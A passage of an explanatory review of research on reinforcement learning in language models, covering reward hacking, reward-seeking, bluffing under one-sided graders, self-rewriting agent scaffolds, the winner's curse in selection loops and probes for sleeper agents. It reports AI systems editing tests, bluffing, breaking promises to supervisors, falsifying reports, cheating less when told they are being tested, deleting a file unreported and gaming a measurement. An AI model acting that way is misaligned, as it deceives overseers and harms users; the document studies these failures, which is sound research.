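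Verma found a similar concentration in a 14-billion-weight model. Across 2,048 tokens of mathematics, 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change in log-probability, mostly where the base model's predictions had been uncertain. Some of this concentration follows from how log-probabilities are calculated. When training raises a token's logit slightly, the token's log-probability rises by that amount times (1 − probability). The same small increase has 500 times as much effect on a token with a probability of 0.5 as on one with a probability of 0.999. An evenly spread change inside the model can therefore produce a concentrated change in its outputs.

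Zhang and colleagues also tested literal sharpening, using a sampler that picks each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability under the base model. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Raised to the fourth power and rescaled, these become about 94%, 6% and 0.1%. The most likely answer becomes more likely, whether or not it is right. On MATH-500 this recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain in three pairs of models, and on AIME it gave no consistent benefit. So RL does more than exaggerate differences in the base model's probabilities, because the reward also changes which answers are more likely.

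At 256 attempts, the base and RL models solved almost the same share of the AIME problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. The base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is statistically supported, but its lead over the base model is less certain. The choices learned through RL apparently help on more problems than the RL model can solve, perhaps because the base model's answers are more varied. The combination runs two models at every step, so it is a research tool rather than a way to get better answers with little compute.

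### Tool use and a single feature

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) traced an RL gain in tool use to a compact set of features. The study compared the base version of Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call software tools, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. Strengthening a single feature reserved for the RL model raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. A crosscoder without reserved features produced a 70-point gain but needed 33 features. The number of features needed therefore depends partly on the type of crosscoder.

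The feature responds to the fixed text around a tool call and affects how readily the model calls tools. In one example, the prompt listed several tools, but the unsteered model found no clear request in it and sensibly asked what the user wanted. The steered model invented a request about splitting a list and called the right tool for it. The scoring program counted this as a success. The team steered the RL model, not the base model. They say they measured a propensity to call tools and do not claim that RL created an ability the base model lacked.

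### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. Training often lasted a few hundred to a couple of thousand steps, and the tasks mostly had short answers that a program could check. Results conflict for the largest models compared, which have 32 billion weights. Yue and colleagues saw crossovers at that size, but Yang retested one of the same models at ordinary answer lengths and could not confirm a crossover after correcting for multiple tests. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-weight RL models each lost only 23 of 2,950 questions and gained 8 and 16 respectively. The narrowing may therefore mainly affect small models. None of these studies covers the much larger RL runs behind the leading commercial systems.

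The type of task seems to matter at least as much as model size. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL's lead in recalling facts shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256, which is expected if RL makes existing ability more reliable. When agents act over several turns, RL's advantage often persists or grows with more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on one category of tool-using tasks, the RL model trailed the base model 33.5% to 36.3% with one attempt but led by four points with 64. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that RL-trained agents stay ahead of their base models as attempts increase, under several algorithms and with models of four and eight billion weights.

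Long tasks could produce this result even if RL only makes each decision more reliable. Suppose a task needs 20 correct decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never be enough. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each decision to 90%, the model completes the whole task 12% of the time. Researchers would call this sharpening if they measured single decisions, but expansion if they measured completed tasks.

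## When does a system learn to serve the grader instead of the task?

Reinforcement learning relies on a grader that can be wrong. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that does the task well and a model that works out what the grader will score highly will earn the same reward. The two models behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when nobody is grading.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

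Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well in an unintended way, such as editing the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. Reward-seeking concerns the reason for the behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information stored in the model that affects its output.

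Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is reward hacking, even if nothing inside it represents a grader. A model is reward-seeking if it writes careful code because it expects the grader to reward careful code. The code is good, but problems start if the model comes to expect the grader to reward something else.

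A game-playing agent from 2022 produced the right output in training by following the wrong rule. Researchers rewarded it for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, so running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running right. More varied training levels would have exposed the mistake. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding variety may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well on every added level.

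Cheating is common in current systems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

A model can also learn bad habits from a grader without cheating. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing never scores lower than saying "I don't know", however small the chance of being right.

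Suppose a model attempts one question ten times. It guesses nine times, getting one right, and says "I don't know" once. The average reward is 0.1, so the right guess has an advantage of +0.9 and each of the other nine attempts has −0.1. The guesses' advantages add up to +0.1, while "I don't know" has −0.1 and becomes less likely next time. If every guess is wrong, all ten rewards are zero and nothing changes, so the reward can make "I don't know" less likely on this question but never more likely.

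A penalty for wrong answers can fix this. If a model is right with probability p and loses λ when it is wrong, answering earns this much on average:

p − λ × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p then scores better on average by answering only if λ is below p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Answering scores an average of 0.4 with a penalty of 1 but −0.2 with a penalty of 3, so training with the higher penalty may teach the model to say "I don't know" even to questions it can usually answer.

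### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied graders that can check one verdict but not its opposite. They asked models whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, which the grader could check by running the program. The grader could not confirm the answer "correct", because tests can miss bugs, so it rewarded that answer without checking. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and always receive the reward.

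Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work, r the payment for one that works, and b the payment for the unchecked verdict. An honest attempt earns p × r on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty should survive if

p × r / b > 1

When p is 0.7, b is 0.8 and r is 1, the ratio is 0.875 and training favours bluffing. Raising r to 1.5 increases the ratio to 1.31, and training then disfavours bluffing.

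Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, program checking and school mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They measured p before RL began. They counted honesty as collapsed if a model gave honest verdicts on at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided it, because practice raised p. In one set of four puzzle runs with a starting ratio of 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Honesty fell sharply in all four, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

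Below the threshold, bluffs replace honest attempts while the remaining honest attempts improve, which is the race in the paper's title. If the honest attempts disappear first, the model gets no more practice and the collapse looks permanent. A control experiment used a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the model's original success rate, whether or not its evidence was valid. Expected rewards started out equal in the two conditions. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with checked evidence survived and two ended in between.

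The simple ratio leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training on those pushes the model towards answering "correct", and the push spills over onto buggy programs. The fuller condition is

p × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ measures the spillover, and p now gives more weight to the cases on which the model still wavers. The spillover fades once the model reliably recognises correct programs, so runs just above the threshold first dip towards bluffing and then climb back. With a ratio of 1.25, one code model called only 26% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps. When the team removed the correct programs from training, it called 92% of them buggy. But by step 30 that model was calling every correct program buggy too.

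Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes a similar problem. After 100 steps of RL at a ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for runs that used the lower ratio from the start.

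One forecast, recorded in advance, gave each of three checked runs a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None recovered, which only weakly supports the forecast because failure was so likely. A harder prediction to get right was that these runs would stay more honest than the matching lottery runs, and they did from step 60 onwards.

The collapsed models still carried information that distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. A linear probe fitted to the activations before RL still scored the two kinds differently in all ten collapsed models that the team examined. Given one random puzzle of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, though it can't show whether the models used this information. The exact thresholds are less certain, since many rest on a single run, and for the code models the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

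### How to change a model's beliefs about its grader

A model can learn to bluff without representing a grader at all, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Testing whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader requires a different experiment. Watching its behaviour can't answer this question while the grader rewards what the developers want.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it is serving the grader. In one hand-picked example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but text attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it would ignore the user and satisfy the grader. But models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. If researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. One model chose what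 users preferred because, according to its reasoning, graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the models' weights by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, all describing a world in which some claim was true. The documents described what graders and other authorities prefer but never showed AI models acting on those preferences, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

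One belief on its own would be ambiguous. Suppose the documents say that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. If the model starts writing them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The team saw models make this kind of inference in early trials. They solved the problem by training two copies of each model on opposite worlds:

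- In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
- In the other, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

A model that follows the grader will write more comprehensions in the first world than in the second, and one that follows users will do the reverse. The team measured the difference in log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), so that differences between rates near 0% or 100% could be compared with differences in the middle of the range.

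To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users for the version trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's existing lean towards the grader, which that version's training had to overcome. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the method is better at comparing two versions of a model than at identifying whom a single model serves.

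### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from an RL run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law about code. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three matters of coding style and two opposite worlds.

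Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose during RL relative to all three other authorities. The balance among those three changed much less. The team examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better, and found that none accounted for the result. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

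Quotation marks and loops have no moral weight, so the researchers ran a further test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, they swapped preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

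| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Changing what the model believed about the grader cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same widening gap between the early and late checkpoints.

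The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The grader's average influence on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

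The o3 result comes from a single RL run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Fine-tuning on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. The list of authorities may also have left out a stronger influence than the grader, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. Because these checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

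Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, which makes negative results hard to interpret. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the new documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Either way, we can't assume that all RL has this effect.

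### Why some traits spread during training

Like procedure A in the earlier example of word problems, a trait spreads during RL if it earns more than the alternative. Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis gives the size of the push. In a group of n answers, of which a share h is expected to have the trait, the expected push is

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

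Suppose a trait adds 0.3 to the reward and each group has eight answers. If 1% of answers have the trait, the push toward it is 7 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.02. If half of them have it, the push is about 0.53, roughly 25 times as strong. A rare trait can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same two ingredients, a trait's starting frequency and its reward advantage, to predict what RL would do to a model after supervised fine-tuning. Its equation for the reward itself is short:

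gain in reward per batch = learning constant × standard deviation of rewards within a group

The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.3 when 90% are right, and zero when all are. With the constant fitted on one run, predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with actual gains across 318 runs. Behaviours relevant to safety could become much more or less common during RL, so testing a model only before this stage could miss large changes.

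Trait Selection Decomposition is a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait. Van der Weij and colleagues introduced it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several RL set-ups and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

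To see why, suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Suppose either habit becomes twice as common with every 100 training steps in an environment where it raises the score.

- After 1,000 steps in a single environment, both habits have doubled ten times, so the trick is still 100 times as common.
- If the 1,000 steps are spread over ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick has doubled only once. Reasoning about the grader has still doubled ten times, and is now about five times as common as any one trick.

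*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with an earlier mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. But sincerely trying to do each task is also a strategy that works everywhere, so variety should favour it over narrow tricks too. Reward-seeking gets its edge over sincere effort from cases in which the grader rewards something the developers don't want. On this argument, fixing the grader's errors matters more than limiting the variety of training.

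### Training for good traits, and lower cheating rates

RL can also spread traits that developers want. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with RL on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and the model improved on a range of alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own in *Beneficial Trait RL* and tried to repeat the result. After 100 steps of training, gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open OpenAI model, showed the traits in new subject areas, did better on alignment tests, and held up better when prompts pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

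The newest commercial models also seem to cheat less. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

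With five repeats of each scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single case of cheating. Small differences among the best models may be chance, but the gap between the best and the worst can't be, so training with RL doesn't inevitably lead to cheating at these rates.

Low rates of cheating on a test could also mean that a model has learned to behave well when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated 34% of the time. When one added line in the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results from one environment. Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added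 line, so some of the improvement seems real.

The same doubt applies to training for good traits. A model that predicts that graders will reward truthfulness will do well on tests of truthfulness. To rule out this explanation, someone would have to apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the trained model and see whether it stays truthful after learning that the grader rewards something else.

### Better graders and removable parameters

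One remedy is to replace a score that models have learned to exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to uncover hidden behaviours in other models by questioning them. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They also tried a simple right-or-wrong reward on models with a planted behaviour. Under these two rewards, the auditors pressed for confessions, manipulated the models they were questioning, or stated conclusions they had not established.

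Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and reward the better one. This was harder to exploit, but to keep false alarms low they also had to include models with nothing to hide, which made up half of each training batch in the best version. That version scored over 99% on avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward did not target realism separately. The auditor varied the scenario systematically and compared the responses instead of pushing for a confession. The judge is still a grader, however, and with longer training the auditor might learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

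Other remedies try to limit what the model learns when cheating does earn reward. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the model a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that rewarded cheating strengthens this motive rather than a more dangerous one. The GRAFT method confines the effects of detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers can remove, but cheating that the detector misses still changes the remaining parameters.

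## What happens when a system can rewrite its own procedures?

Raising a score can change the program around a model as well as the model's weights. This program, called a scaffold or harness, contains the prompts, the tools the model can use, the notes it keeps and the code that decides what happens next. A scaffold is ordinary text and code, so a language model that can program can rewrite its own. The basic loop has four steps:

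1. A model reads the current scaffold and a record of failed tasks, then proposes an edit.
2. The edited system attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
3. The loop keeps the edit if the score rises and discards it otherwise.
4. The next round starts from the version that the loop kept.

The model's weights stay frozen throughout. Instead of moving billions of numbers slightly, the score decides which whole edits survive.

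### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system began as a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a failed task and suggested one general improvement. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote that improvement into its own code.

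The system did not simply keep the best version. It kept an archive of every variant that could still edit code, which was about half of those it produced, and drew the next parent at random using these weights:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

A variant that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker variant. This helps because a poor variant can lead to a good one. The best agent's ancestors included two variants that scored worse than their parents.

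The team ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in Python software, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the system with one part changed:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring variant | 39.7% | 30.0% |
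| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working variant | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every edit, the system still achieved 19 points of its 30-point gain on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not require the agent to become better at improving itself. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is repeatable. A single run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

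The system used the 50 Polyglot tasks in the table to choose its best agent. On all 225 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If the agent again solved 38% of the original 50, it solved about 29% of the other 175. The score on those 175 would then have roughly doubled, a gain of about 14 points compared with 24 on the original 50.

### Edits that people can read

A programmer can read the edits line by line. One let the agent view selected lines of a file, and another let it replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. A third made the agent try again, for up to three attempts in total, if its fix was empty or changed only test files. Later edits had the agent make several attempts and used a model to choose the best. If the model chooses well, this can turn a high pass@k into a higher score on a single submission.

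After reinforcement learning, researchers need tools such as sparse autoencoders and ablation to form even a rough idea of what changed. When a system rewrites its own procedures, they can read the change, remove it and rerun the benchmark, but they can't tell from reading it how much it helps. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same editing tool performed very differently. In a separate experiment, one variant earned a perfect score by changing the measurement instead of the behaviour.

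An edit's effect also depends on the model that runs it. The agent developed on SWE-bench did much better than the starting agent when the team switched both to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59.5% against 19.0%) and somewhat better with o3-mini (33.0% against 23.0%). The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped other models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three extra tasks out of 225 each. The team counts this as generalisation too, but differences that small could be chance.

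Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

Notes that an agent writes for itself are equally readable, but their effect can be as hard to predict. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines two methods in which an agent keeps a written memory of what it learned as it works through a series of tasks. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%.

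Some edits may also help only because they make the system do more work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically edited scaffolds with simple methods that used a similar budget while solving the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the edited scaffolds did no better and generalised little to new tasks. When the researchers tailored the editing to particular tasks, it beat their search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games and by 11% on another set of games.

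### Successors in 2026

Later systems changed how the loop chooses a parent, what information the editing model is given and which parts of the system it can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a variant partly by how well its descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, edits its own tools while solving a task.

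Earlier systems showed the editing model one failed attempt at a time. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets it compare a variant's attempts at different tasks, or two variants' attempts at the same task. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this system raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, it raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%.

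The lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, but another result suggests that single runs vary a good deal. Without comparisons between variants, the system scored 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it still had an extra way of editing.

The results on other benchmarks are more reassuring. Without further editing, the scaffold developed on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%, and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from 41.7% to 55.0%. The Huxley-Gödel scaffold scored 13.3% and 43.3% on the same two benchmarks, so most of its large gain on Polyglot did not carry over.

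Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, kept the tasks that guided the search separate from the tasks that measured the result. Their method predicts how good an edit will be before running it, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. These are the average scores on the held-out tasks over twelve runs:

| | Starting scaffold | Huxley-Gödel selection | New method |
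|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |

The gains are modest, at about four to eight points. The starting scaffold ran tests and retried once, so it already included some of the easiest improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that suggested its improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Their system added a tracker that compared scores across rounds and a memory of what it had tried. One note in that memory recorded that an edit had gone too far and made the agent accept 94% of the research papers it was reviewing.

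On held-out papers, agreement with real acceptance decisions rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an agent that people had designed. The starting 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The same caveat applies to a second test, in which the team used the improved editing procedure on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the improved procedure produced graders with 63% accuracy, while the original procedure was still at 0%.

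When the researchers let both systems edit their own procedures for 200 rounds, the one that started with the better procedure reached 64% and the other reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better procedure sped up early progress, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models stayed frozen, and the system could not change how it was scored.

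### Why the best of many variants looks too good

All these loops produce many variants and keep the ones with high scores, and a high score can come from luck. Suppose fifty variants each have a true success rate of 50%, and a team scores each one on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The highest of fifty random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. The top-scoring variant should therefore score about 50 + 2.25 × 5, or 61%, even though no variant is better than any other. If each variant were tested on 400 tasks, the top score would be about 56%.

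If the variants all attempt the same tasks, some of the luck is common to all of them, so picking the best one produces a smaller apparent gain. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, every variant solves the same 40, fails the same 40 and has an even chance on each of the other 20. The best of fifty variants is then expected to score about 55%, although each variant's expected score is 50%.

Real variants do differ in quality, but much of the winner's lead can still be luck. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement error has one of 5, then the share of a measured lead that is real is on average

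2² / (2² + 5²) = 0.14

The best of fifty would score about 62%, and its true success rate would be about 52%. Luck on this scale can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% score on SWE-bench, though. If 80 variants all had a true success rate of 20% and the team scored each on a separate sample of 60 tasks, the best would score about 33% on average.

Testing on new tasks corrects the inflated score because luck on the first tasks does not carry over. If the team retests the 61% winner on 100 new tasks, its expected score is 50%. It may get 45% or 55%, but it is as likely to score below 50% as above it.

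Testing on new tasks works only while the team doesn't use those tasks to choose a variant. Suppose the team repeats the whole search ten times, tests the ten winners on the same 100 new tasks and reports the best result. The expected result is about 58%, because the team has again picked the luckiest of several equally good variants. The score becomes inflated in the same way, but more slowly, if the team checks each new version on those tasks and keeps working on whichever does best.

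Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same tasks, and the researchers held out 600 others. With 16 tasks in the loop, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace.

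They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. These are its average gains in percentage points when it chose between prompts using 16 tasks:

| | Gain on the 16 tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

This shows that the score a loop uses to choose between versions can greatly exaggerate progress, even when some of the progress is real. It does not undermine GEPA's published results, which were measured on separate test sets.

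Testing prompts on more tasks made the reported gains more accurate but did not always produce better prompts. GEPA's held-out gains did not grow with the number of tasks, perhaps because the 16-task test let it try about ten times as many prompts on the same budget. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help Hu and Tang's own loops either.

Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused tasks removed the bias on average and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the gains, and the researchers estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

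Replacing the benchmark with a prediction can create the same bias. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to suggest changes to how other models are trained. Testing every suggestion would have required tens of thousands of training runs, so they used a second model's predictions of the gains as rewards. This favours suggestions that the second model overrates. The team therefore periodically tested some of the highest-rated suggestions and gave the second model the results. Without these corrections, its rankings eventually became worse than random.

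## How can changes inside a model be detected?

Small changes to billions of weights, unlike edits to a scaffold, are hard to link to specific skills, so researchers mostly compare activations. In a method called model diffing, they run the old and new versions of a model on the same text and look for differences in what each computes. The progress measures for grokking were similar, but they required a full description of the procedure the model ended up learning, which nobody has for a large language model.

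### Probes

A researcher trains a probe to recognise some property of a text, such as whether it is harmful, by supplying a model's activations and the correct labels. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of (0.6, 0.8), the activations (2, 1) score 2.0 and the activations (−1, 0) score −0.6, so a cutoff anywhere between those scores separates them. Researchers can study training by checking whether a property that was easy to read from one checkpoint is still easy to read from the next.

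A probe can detect only properties that someone thought to label, and it can't show that the model uses them. A complicated probe is especially weak evidence, because it may compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with one trained on random representations. They also warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the model does not represent the property.

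Sometimes it is enough to know that the relevant information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave harmfully only when the input contains a trigger. MacDiarmid's team took questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average activations for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. The resulting direction ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, although the team built it without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The team thinks it worked because the two kinds of input produced very different activations, so the detector might miss subtler behaviour.

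### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs need no labels. In the original design, an SAE learns to rebuild a model's activations from a short list of active features by minimising

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most feature strengths to zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what it represents.

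*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on each checkpoint can't be compared directly, because they learn different dictionaries of features. A concept that is one feature in one dictionary may be spread over several in another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to carry a map of how features affect one another from one training run to another. Matching features one to one reproduced only 22% of the map, while letting several features stand in for one reproduced 57%.

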